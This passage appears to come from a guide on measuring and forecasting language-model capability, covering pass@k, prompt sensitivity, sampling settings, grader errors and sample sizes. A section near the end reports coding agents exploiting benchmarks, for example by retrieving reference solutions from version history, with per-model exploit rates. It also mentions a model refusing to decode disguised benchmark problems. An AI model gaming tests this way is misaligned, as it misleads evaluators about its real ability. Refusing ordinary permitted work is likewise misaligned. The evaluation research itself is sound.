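SE(k) is the standard error across problems. The multiplier q is set so that the largest standardised deviation anywhere on the curve stays below q in 95% of the simulations. Yang accepts a crossing only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

Yang first tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had studied, on 1,000 problems. He used 64 to 256 samples per problem and answer limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. All four showed visible crossings between k = 25 and k = 74, but only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met the criterion, and only narrowly. No crossing survived correction for the number of tests. These results do not refute the original finding, because the problems were different and the losses were small enough that a test on 1,000 problems could miss them. For one of the nine models, Yang estimated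 that the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss.

The result also depended on the token limit. For DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same 1,000 problems gave no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a supported one at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's.

Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, and drew 128 samples per problem from each model.

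| Trained model | Change at k = 1 | Change at k = 128 | Supported crossing | Base model takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes | Between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes | Between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No | Not observed |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No | Not established |

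Some models therefore do show crossings, but the crossings are small and many models show none. ProRL showed one on competition mathematics despite unusually long training, so long training alone does not prevent crossings there.

The losses came from a few problems. DeepScaleR never solved 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and it solved about 12 that the base model had never solved. The net loss of 21 problems out of 1,060 accounts for the two-point drop. Training also had different effects on equally hard problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On the lost problems, more than half the trained models' answers repeated a single wrong result. This fits the explanation in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) that training helps when the model's most common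 answer is correct, and hurts when the model sometimes gives the correct answer but gives a wrong one more often.

In a further experiment, Yang trained one small Qwen model in several ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems. He drew 256 samples per problem, then 4,096 fresh samples for each of the 700 hardest. All four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model near k = 200 and were 10 to 17 problems behind at k = 4,096, although only one crossing met his criterion. A version trained on reference solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead.

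Because of the resolution floor, pass@k data cannot show that a model could never solve a problem. As Ye explains, the data give a useful lower bound on the share of problems a model could ever solve, but almost no upper bound.

### Rare luck and reliability thresholds

If a model's success probability p on each attempt is above zero, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, whether the model succeeds by skill or by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, on which a base model reached 100% within 8,192 attempts. Uniform random guessing among the 30 answers would give a pass@1 of 3.3% and a pass@128 of 98.7%.

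They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves at least a stated fraction of the time, which they call Cover@τ:

Cover@τ = (number of problems with p ≥ τ) / N

In the earlier example, model A scores 50% at every threshold above zero. Model B scores 100% at thresholds up to 0.2 and 0% above that. A low threshold shows how many problems a model can sometimes solve, and a high one shows how many it solves dependably.

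Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) · Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 10, half the weight is on thresholds below 6.7%, and at k = 128, half is on thresholds below 0.54%. A large-k score therefore gives almost no information about how reliably a model solves a problem.

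Thresholds can also change rankings. Dragoi and colleagues trained one model with several reinforcement learning algorithms and tested the results on unfamiliar types of mathematics problem. GRPO and a variant called GSPO had nearly equal pass@1 scores (17.9% and 18.0%), but GRPO led 22.7% to 20.3% at a threshold of 0.2, and GSPO led 15.4% to 12.0% at 0.8. The base model scored 14.9% at 0.2 and 1.1% at 0.8.

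The measure is also hard to estimate from few samples. With ten samples per problem, a problem whose p is exactly 0.2 yields fewer than two successes 38% of the time. A tester who compared c/n with the threshold would therefore give model B a Cover@0.2 of about 62% instead of 100%. As with pass@k when k exceeds n, no unbiased estimator exists, because a step function of p is not a polynomial. Ye shows that, with a moderate n, confidence intervals can still bound fairly tightly the share of problems solved at least half the time.

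Whether rare successes deserve credit depends on how the model will be used. A proof that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts is as valuable as one it finds every time, if a proof checker can identify it. The same success rate is of no use in an adviser whose answers nobody checks, because nearly all of the answers would be wrong.

### Matching k to the forecasting question

| Forecasting question | Suitable measure |
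|---|---|
| How often will a single request succeed? | pass@1 |
| How many problems will a system solve if it can check up to k attempts at each? | pass@k |
| How often will an agent handle the same request correctly k times in a row? | pass^k |
| How many kinds of task will users be able to rely on? | Share of problems with p above a stated threshold |
| On how many problems will pass/fail training find a correct answer to reinforce? | pass@k, with k equal to the attempts per problem in training |

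For a system that retries, k should match the number of attempts its operator's budget allows. For training, k is often 8 or 16. A behaviour with a 0.5% chance of appearing in each attempt would be absent from about 96% of groups of eight attempts, which helps explain why training that rewards only complete successes can fail.

A base model's pass@k can also give some indication of its pass@1 after further training, as the 29 GSM8K problems suggest, but it is a poor estimate of the size of the gain. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found that pass@1 after training remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

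A trend across models should use the same k for every model. The choice of k affects the trend's slope, including the exponents in compute scaling laws, and can reverse its direction. In the MATH500 results above, the score rises by 13 points from the base model to the trained one at k = 1 but falls by 3.2 points at k = 256. A forecaster who expects newer models to have had more reinforcement learning should therefore plot the trend for at least one small and one large k before describing it as a change in capability.

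## Fixing the prompt, answer format, sampling settings and grader

Scores at the same k are still not comparable if testers ran the models differently, because a pass rate depends on the test procedure as well as the model. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues measured Devstral-2's pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified at 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other.

Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the settings behind the published AIME 2024 scores of 21 open models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, answer limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), and the number of runs from 1 to 64. They then retested many of the models under common conditions. The Open-RS developers had reported that three of their models gained 10 to 15% over the base model on several mathematics tests. In the retest, the three scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with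 28.7% for the base model.

### Prompt wording and layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, showed that changing only the letter case, spacing or separators in a prompt can shift a score considerably. Later work calls this prompt sensitivity. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured it on newer models, using six multiple-choice benchmarks and four kinds of change that leave the correct answer the same. The table gives the average loss, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of each kind.

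| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters at the start or end | Added context, such as a persona | Rewording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
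| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

A typical change lowers the score by less than this, because the table shows the worst of several variants and each variant was run only once. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so a slight shift in probabilities could flip the answer. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, although run-to-run noise could explain some of these changes in rank.

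Rewording seems to matter less when a model can reason before it answers. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tried five versions of the standing instructions for a small Qwen model on MATH500, and accuracy changed only modestly. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 grade-school problems, and changing the names or numbers in them lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. *Magenta* (2026) reworded every AIME 2026 problem. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% for a model with 375 billion parameters and from 80.0% to 70.0% for one with 7 billion. These drops amount to one problem and three problems, so both could be due to chance.

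*From Failing to Passing* cites work by Larbi and colleagues in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete task descriptions cut pass@1 on coding tasks by 20 to 40%. A tester who removes information from a problem statement to save tokens may therefore make the benchmark harder.

For a coding agent, the existing codebase acts as part of the prompt. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on codebases rewritten without changing what the programs do. The rewrites swapped the branches of if-statements, renamed variables and inserted code that never runs. The study used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Four models, each in two scaffolds, attempted each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, for 17,280 runs.

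The rewriting lowered the average success rate in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, by up to 6.7 points. The loss was statistically significant in six combinations, compared with about one expected by chance. Three tasks accounted for roughly two-thirds of the largest loss. The rewritten programs behaved the same as the originals but were somewhat harder to read, because some of the inserted code contained search terms from the bug report and sent agents to the wrong place.

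To detect prompt sensitivity, a tester can run several prompts several times each and compare the prompts' average scores. Those averages would differ somewhat even if the prompts were equivalent, so the run-to-run noise has to come off:

variance due to prompts ≈ variance of the prompt averages − (variance of a single run) / (runs per prompt)

Suppose the tester runs five prompts four times each. If the standard deviation is 3 points across prompt averages and 4 points across runs of the same prompt, the prompts contribute a variance of 9 − 16/4 = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half the variance in most open models' results to the prompt, but with one run per condition they could not subtract the variance between runs, and they describe their figure as an upper bound.

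Every model on a trend should receive the same text, down to the spaces and line breaks. Evaluators should also record the tokenizer version, because identical text can be split into different tokens. When Jain, Day and Can (2026) varied the tokenization of the same text in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, a model solved some problems it had otherwise missed and failed others.

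### Chat templates and worked examples

Developers train chat models on text formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's message from the reply. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models with a mathematics instruction inside the template, with the template alone, and with the bare question. Chat models did best with both the instruction and the template, and lost accuracy without the template. Some base models may do better with the bare question.

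Using the same prompt for every model can therefore favor some models over others. In the dispute over reinforcement learning, Yue and colleagues gave each base model and its trained version the same prompt, which removes one difference but may suit one of them better. A tester can check this by running both models with both prompts. If the gap between the models changes with the prompt, a single figure for the gain from training is misleading.

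Worked examples in the prompt show the model what kind of answer to give. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that these examples make models less sensitive to the layout around the question, and that for most models the first example had the largest effect. However, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which reordering the examples changed accuracy by a large amount, and the best order for one model was often not the best for another.

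A trend should use the same worked examples in the same order for every score, or average each score over several random orders. Combining old scores obtained with worked examples and new scores obtained without them changes the method partway through the trend.

### Does prompt sensitivity shrink as models improve?

If an awkward prompt lowered every model's score by the same number of points, the trend line would shift down without changing slope, but a loss that varies with model size changes the slope. Going by the averages in the table above, a prompt that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 11.5 points would lower the 70B model's by 5.7, so the larger model's gain would appear nearly 6 points too big.

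Several results suggest that sensitivity does shrink. Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models on prompts that differed in details such as letter case, and found that larger models within a family were more stable. However, they measured changes in how combinations of words affected the model's output, not changes in pass rates. Jain and colleagues followed one model through training and found that the internal differences caused by splitting the same text into different tokens shrank in most layers, but not in the last.

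*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised AIME problems in 13 ways, such as by reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode them. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while two open models' scores fell by 47% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the disguised text. This is a much harsher test than ordinary rewording, and it partly measures decoding ability.

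In other results, larger or stronger models are sometimes more sensitive to such changes. GPT-5 lost more on average than the smallest Qwen model in the table, and the Qwen losses do not fall steadily with size. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites measurements by Cao and colleagues showing that the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 to 0.156 between the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions about images, the variation between prompt formats fell with size from 7.1 to 2.6 points in one model family but rose from 3.9 to 5.9 in another. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the stronger models, had the largest loss in the rewritten-code experiment.

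Part of the disagreement may come from the scale of measurement. Suppose a better prompt always multiplies the odds of passing by 1.5. A model at 2% then rises to 3%, one at 50% rises to 60%, and one at 95% rises to 96.6%. Measured in percentage points, sensitivity grows and then shrinks as the model improves, even though the effect on the odds is constant. This could also help explain why *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which tested 132,000 prompt variants, found the least variation among the prompts with the highest scores.

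The evidence does not support a general correction for model size. A forecaster has to measure the spread across prompts at both ends of the trend, and ideally compare the two spreads in log-odds as well as in points.

### Answer format and extraction

A strict grader can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. This happens when the prompt requires the result in a marked box and the model writes "the answer is 7" without one, or when the grader compares text and the model writes 0.5 where the reference answer has 1/2. Weaker models are likely to break format rules more often, so a strict grader can make a gain in following instructions look like a gain in mathematics.

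The tester can detect this by marking the same saved answers with two programs, one strict and one that recognises equivalent expressions, then reading the answers that the two mark differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend the second kind.

Extraction can also be too lenient. If the program accepts any boxed number that matches the reference, a model that boxes five candidates gets five guesses in one attempt. The program should read the answer from one fixed place, usually the last box.

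Changing the answer format sometimes changes the task. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tests each model with five prompts. On reasoning questions, its baseline prompt calls for only the letter of the correct option, while another calls for step-by-step reasoning in up to 256 tokens. The second prompt lets the model do more computation before it answers, so part of the difference in scores comes from reasoning. A trend estimate should treat the two prompts as separate conditions.

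### Temperature and the number of attempts

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The sampling program divides these scores by a number called the temperature, then turns them into probabilities. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely tokens. The top_p setting restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total.

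Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 on three mathematics benchmarks, and pass@1 changed by up to 15 points. Varying top_p changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures generally gave higher but less stable scores.

The best temperature also depends on k. Chen and colleagues found that for one of their Codex models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. To see how this can happen, suppose a benchmark has one easy problem and one hard one. Each sample succeeds with probability 0.9 on the easy problem and 0.002 on the hard one at a low temperature, and 0.6 and 0.03 at a high temperature. The low temperature then gives a higher average pass@1 (0.45 versus 0.32), but the high temperature gives a higher average pass@100 (0.98 versus 0.59) because repeated sampling is much more likely to solve the hard problem.

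| k | pass@k at the low temperature | pass@k at the high temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 31.5% |
| 10 | 51.0% | 63.1% |
| 100 | 59.1% | 97.6% |

With one attempt, the loss on the easy problem outweighs the small gain on the hard one. With 100 attempts, the model solves the easy problem at either temperature, so only the hard problem affects which temperature scores higher.

On a single problem the best temperature is the same for every k, because anything that raises p raises pass@k. On a benchmark, k decides which problems carry the weight. If p rises by a small fraction δ of its value, that problem's pass@k rises by about

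δ · k · p · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

A small relative increase in p, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, raises pass@k most when p = 1/k. At k = 100, a 10% increase in p adds 3.7 percentage points to a problem's pass@100 if p is 0.01, but only 0.1 points if p is 0.0001 and almost nothing if p is 0.5. So the best temperature for pass@100 is roughly the one that works best on problems the model solves about once in 100 attempts.

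In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) confirmed this pattern on coding, mathematics and multiple-choice problems. They sampled four models about 1,500 times per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. A problem's success probability nearly always had a single peak as the temperature rose. Some problems were solvable at temperature 0 and became less so, while others failed at 0, improved up to some point and then declined. The best mixture of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the temperature separately for each k.

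A curve of pass@k against k measured at a single temperature thus understates what the model could reach at some values of k. Using one temperature can also skew comparisons between models, since it may suit some better than others. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning it for each model. Scores tuned this way can still be used in a trend if the tuning rule stays fixed, with the same candidate temperatures for every model, the same k as in the reported score, and a separate set of problems for tuning. Those problems need not match the benchmark closely in difficulty. When Orly and colleagues tuned on mixes of problems with very different difficulty, about 90% of the chosen temperatures lowered the score by less than 10%.

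### Token limits

A model that reaches its token limit before giving an answer normally fails the attempt. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduce accuracy, especially on long problems, and that the size of the effect varies with the model and the benchmark. In Yang's experiments, the limit also determined whether two pass@k curves crossed.

The share of answers that hit the limit shows whether the limit matters. If 30 of 100 answers pass and 20 are cut off, the pass rate without a limit would be between 30% and 50%. Dropping the unfinished answers would give 30/80, or 37.5%, but this assumes they would have passed as often as the rest. That is probably too optimistic, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers are more often wrong even when the model finishes them.

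A token limit that was generous for older models can cut off answers from newer ones that reason at greater length, flattening the trend for reasons largely unrelated to ability. The tester can set the limit high enough that every model finishes nearly all its answers. Alternatively, the tester can treat one fixed limit as a budget, and the trend then shows what models achieve within that many tokens.

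### Scaffold, software and hardware

A scaffold affects an agent's score through the tools it provides, how much code it shows at once and how many steps it allows. No scaffold is best on every benchmark. On unmodified code, Mahmud and colleagues found that the simple scaffold mini-SWE-agent resolved 89.1% of their SWE-bench Verified tasks, averaged over four models, compared with 81.2% for the more elaborate OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode resolved more tasks than mini-SWE-agent, 79.3% compared with 76.4%.

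Some scaffolds contain hidden attempts. If a scaffold generates five repairs, runs its own tests and submits the most promising one, the operator can report the result as pass@1 even though the model made five tries. Readers should check the number of tokens or the cost per task before comparing that result with another model's single try.

A tester can measure how much the scaffold contributes by running at least two models in at least two scaffolds. To measure a trend in models alone, the tester should keep the scaffold the same, including its limits on steps and cost. Testing each model with its best available scaffold is also useful, but the resulting trend combines progress in models and scaffolds.

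The software and hardware beneath the scaffold can also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 with two evaluation programs, using the same hardware, sampling settings and seeds, and got 22.2% and 17.7%. Each figure is an average of three runs, so the gap could be noise. One small model's AIME 2024 average varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. If each average covers ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest averages. The hardware may account for the rest, so a tester who has to change machines should first rerun a model with a known score.

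### Grader errors and lucky guesses

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong program because the unit tests are weak. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, counting from zero. A faulty program that adds up all the odd numbers still returns the correct total of 8 on the list 3, 4, 5, 6, and it would pass any test suite in which every odd number is in an even position. A grader can also reject a right answer because of strict parsing or an error in the reference solution.

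Let s be the probability that a sampled answer is truly correct, f the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and r the share of correct answers that it rejects. The success probability that the tester observes is then

p = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f

Suppose the model cannot solve a problem, so s = 0, but the grader accepts one wrong answer in 200. Pass@1 on that problem is 0.5%, while pass@100 is 39%. A grader error rate too small to notice at k = 1 can therefore produce a large part of the score at k = 100.

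If the grader wrongly rejects correct answers at random, retries eventually make up for it on any problem the model solves fairly often. But if it rejects every correct answer to a certain problem, the score for that problem is zero at every k. When the model's true success probability is 0.1, this lowers the problem's score by 10 points at k = 1, 65 at k = 10 and nearly 100 at k = 100.

To find these errors, a tester should read a sample of passes as well as failures, concentrating on problems the model passed only once or twice in many attempts. Those problems contribute most of the gain at large k and are the most likely to contain accidental passes. On a coding benchmark, the tester can also add tests and regrade the saved programs to see how many that passed before still pass.

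Capable agents can also look for weaknesses in the test. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked 3,810 passing runs for evidence that the agent had exploited the benchmark, for instance by finding the reference solution in the code's version history. The table gives their results for SWE-bench Pro, counting a task if any passing attempt at it involved a confirmed exploit.

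| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The agents did not all have the same access to the network and the version history, so the differences do not measure the models' inclinations alone. The differences are still large enough to distort a trend. If a model passes 80% of tasks and exploits the test on 68% of those, it has shown legitimate solutions to only about 26% of all tasks. Without exploits, it could score anywhere from about 26% to 80%, because it might have solved some or all of the exploited tasks properly. Determining that score requires rerunning the model with the loophole closed.

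Guessing can pass even a perfect grader. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess is right once in 1,000 attempts:

pass@k = 1 − 0.999^k

AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so the chance that at least one of k uniform guesses is right is 1% at k = 10, 9.5% at k = 100 and 63% at k = 1,000. If a model can solve 20 of the 30 problems in a year's AIME and guesses uniformly on the other ten, the guesses add about six problems on average at k = 1,000 and raise its score from 67% to 88%.

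Real models do not guess uniformly. A model that narrows a problem down to 20 plausible answers, one of them correct, and picks among them at random has a 96% chance of success within 64 attempts, while a model that repeats the same wrong answer never succeeds. Marking the model's answers to each problem against the reference answer to a different problem gives a rough estimate of how much of the score coincidence could produce, since any passes must be coincidences. This check misses guesses that partial reasoning has narrowed down. Detecting those requires reading the model's working, which Wen and colleagues did with a second language model.

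### A protocol for a trend

Before running any model, the forecaster should write perhaps five prompts that ask for the same thing in different words and layouts, then test every model on the same problems with all five. The forecaster can fit the trend separately for each prompt, which shows the uncertainty in the slope as well as in the scores. Here is an invented example with three prompts and three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before.

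| Prompt | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Gain per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 44% | 58% | 14 points |
| B | 22% | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| C | 34% | 45% | 56% | 11 points |
| Average | 28.7% | 43.0% | 57.3% | 14.3 points |

The forecaster would report a gain of 14.3 points per tenfold increase, with a range of 11 to 18 across prompts. The large model's scores differ by only two points across prompts, so testing prompts only on the newest model would have missed most of the uncertainty. Using each model's best prompt would give a gain of 12 points, but the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the best prompt should be chosen on a separate set of problems.

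The forecaster should keep everything else the same for every point on the trend: the chat template, any worked examples, the sampling settings or the rule for tuning them, the token limit, the scaffold, the software versions and the grader. The forecaster should also save every sampled answer and publish the share that hit the token limit or had no readable result. If someone later finds a fault in the grader, the forecaster can regrade the saved answers and correct the whole trend at once.

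Some changes are unavoidable, for example when a new model does not work with an old scaffold. The forecaster should then run at least one weak and one strong earlier model under both the old and the new procedure. If both scores shift by the same amount, a constant correction can join the two parts of the trend. Otherwise the old points need rerunning, because a constant correction would leave a false change of slope where the procedures meet. Companies can change the software behind hosted models without notice, so it helps to retest one openly downloadable model and one hosted model each time the forecaster adds a point to the trend.

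## Deciding how many problems and runs are enough

Even when all models get the same prompt, settings and grader, their scores depend partly on chance, both in the models' answers and in the choice of problems. A tester who knows how much each source of chance contributes can decide whether to add more runs or more problems.

### The variance of a benchmark score

Suppose a benchmark's N problems are a random sample from a wider class, and the model attempts each one n times. The observed pass rate on a problem, c/n, varies partly because success probabilities differ between problems. The variance of these probabilities is the between-problem variance. On a problem with success probability p, the observed rate also varies around p by chance, with variance p(1 − p)/n. The average of p(1 − p) over the class is the within-problem variance of a single run.

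The law of total variance says that the two sources add up, so one problem's pass rate has a variance of between + within/n. The score is the mean of N independent pass rates, which divides the variance by N:

variance of the score = (between-problem variance + within-problem variance / n) / N

Adding runs per problem raises n and shrinks only the within-problem term, while adding problems shrinks both terms. The same formula holds for pass@k if you replace each problem's p with its pass@k and within/n with the variance of the estimator on one problem.

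For pass/fail answers, the between-problem and within-problem variances always sum to m(1 − m), where m is the model's true average score. A tester who runs each problem once can therefore estimate the total from the score alone, but cannot tell how it divides. That takes at least two runs per problem:

within ≈ average over problems of [n/(n − 1)] · (c/n) · (1 − c/n)

between ≈ variance of c/n across problems − within/n

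Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the between-problem and within-problem variance for 16 models on 99 coding problems. For GPT-4.1, these were 0.188 and 0.055. With those values, the formula gives standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in a score) as shown below.

| Problems | Runs per problem | Standard error for new problems | Standard error for these problems |
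|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 5.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 99 | 5 | 4.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 99 | 25 | 4.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 99 | Unlimited | 4.4 points | 0 |
| 198 | 1 | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

For new problems, doubling the size of the benchmark helps more than running the model forever on the old one.

The last column is for the fixed-benchmark target, where the between-problem term drops out and leaves a variance of within/(nN). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives two cases where this target makes sense: a driving test whose questions everyone can read in advance, and a list of important open problems. A forecast that some model will reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified by a certain date also uses this target. But a forecast that models will be able to repair most bugs of a certain kind concerns bugs outside the benchmark, so it needs the population target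 and its larger error.

### What repeated runs can buy

Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site, in March 2026 and dropped one because of missing responses. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. The site's judge marked the programs.

With five runs on each of 99 problems, the correct 95% interval for GPT-4.1's score is 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for these 99. Pooling the results as 495 independent trials instead gives an interval 8.6 points wide. Across the models, the pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set.

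Pooling fails because repeated runs on the same problem usually give the same result. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so the later runs added little information about how it would do on other problems. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true population score only 60 to 72% of the time.

To get an interval for new problems, Zhou and colleagues used a bootstrap, which imitates fresh data by resampling the existing data. They drew 99 problems with replacement, drew five runs with replacement within each, and recomputed the score. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. When they compared models using the same resampled problems for each, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. Those pairs included the top three models,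 which scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%.

Compared with one run, unlimited repetition can divide the variance by at most

1 + within / between

The median value was 1.34. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so repeated runs could narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%. The limit was 23% for the least consistent model and 2% for the most consistent. These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature. Runs would probably disagree more at the higher temperatures common in pass@k work, or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

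More problems are not always the better purchase, though, because somebody has to write and check each one. If the budget covers both problems and runs, the variance is lowest at

best n = √[(within / between) × (cost of one problem / cost of one run)]

In the study, the ratio of the median within-problem variance to the median between-problem variance is 0.28. At that ratio, five runs per problem is best if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. If new problems are free, one run per problem is best.

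The interval widens only a little when the number of runs per problem isn't optimal. If problems cost ten times as much as that, the best number of runs would be about 16, but using five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If they cost a tenth as much, five runs would be too many and would widen it by 9%.

A tester using an existing benchmark usually cannot add problems and can choose only the number of runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs to see whether more would help. Such a pilot gives a rough answer. When they used half the problems to estimate the ceiling for the other half, the typical error was about 0.2 to 0.3, which is large compared with the 0.34 by which the median ceiling exceeds 1.

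### Detecting small gains on the same tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A reported gain of two or three points, based on one run of each agent, may therefore be noise.

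Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation was 1.0 to 1.8 points, and in all six pairings of model and scaffold it was at least as large as at the recommended temperature. In theory, a model at temperature 0 always picks the most likely token, but small rounding differences in parallel hardware can change which token that is. In one case, two runs of the same model wrote identical text for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Temperature 0 also lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

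To plan a comparison, the tester chooses the smallest gain worth detecting and calculates

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation of one run / gain)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36.

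The two studies are compatible because they estimate different quantities. Every run in the SWE-bench experiment used the same 500 tasks, so the variance between runs doesn't include variance between problems. Nine or 36 runs can show which agent is better on those tasks, but not how either agent would score on new ones.

DeepSWE-preview in its stronger scaffold illustrates the gap. It averaged 34.4%, so the total variance per task is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs over 500 tasks implies a within-problem variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11, so the variance between problems is about the same. After 36 runs, the standard error would be 0.25 points for these tasks and 1.5 points for new ones, compared with 2.1 points for new tasks after one run. Repeating runs helps more here than it did on the LeetCode problems because long agent runs are less consistent,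 but even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of about 1.5 points for new tasks.

Comparing two models changes the calculation again. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 problems. Model A has a 90% chance of success on each of half the problems and a 10% chance on each of the rest, and model B's chance is 4 percentage points higher on every problem.

| Runs per problem | Standard error of A's score for new problems | Standard error of B's lead for new problems |
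|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 25 | 4.0 points | 0.8 points |

Comparing two models on the same problems removes all the error from the choice of problems only if the models differ by the same amount on every problem. In that case, an unlucky choice lowers both scores equally, and the only error left in the difference is noise in the models' answers, which repeated runs average out. Real models differ more on some problems than on others, so some error from the choice of problems remains.

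Wang measured both sources of noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models. For close pairs, the noise in the answers usually outweighed the noise from the choice of problems. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half of that from the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth for two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point. On HumanEval, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points when each model is run once on separate problems. It falls to 8 points when both models are given the same problems, and to between 2 and 4 when many runs are also averaged.

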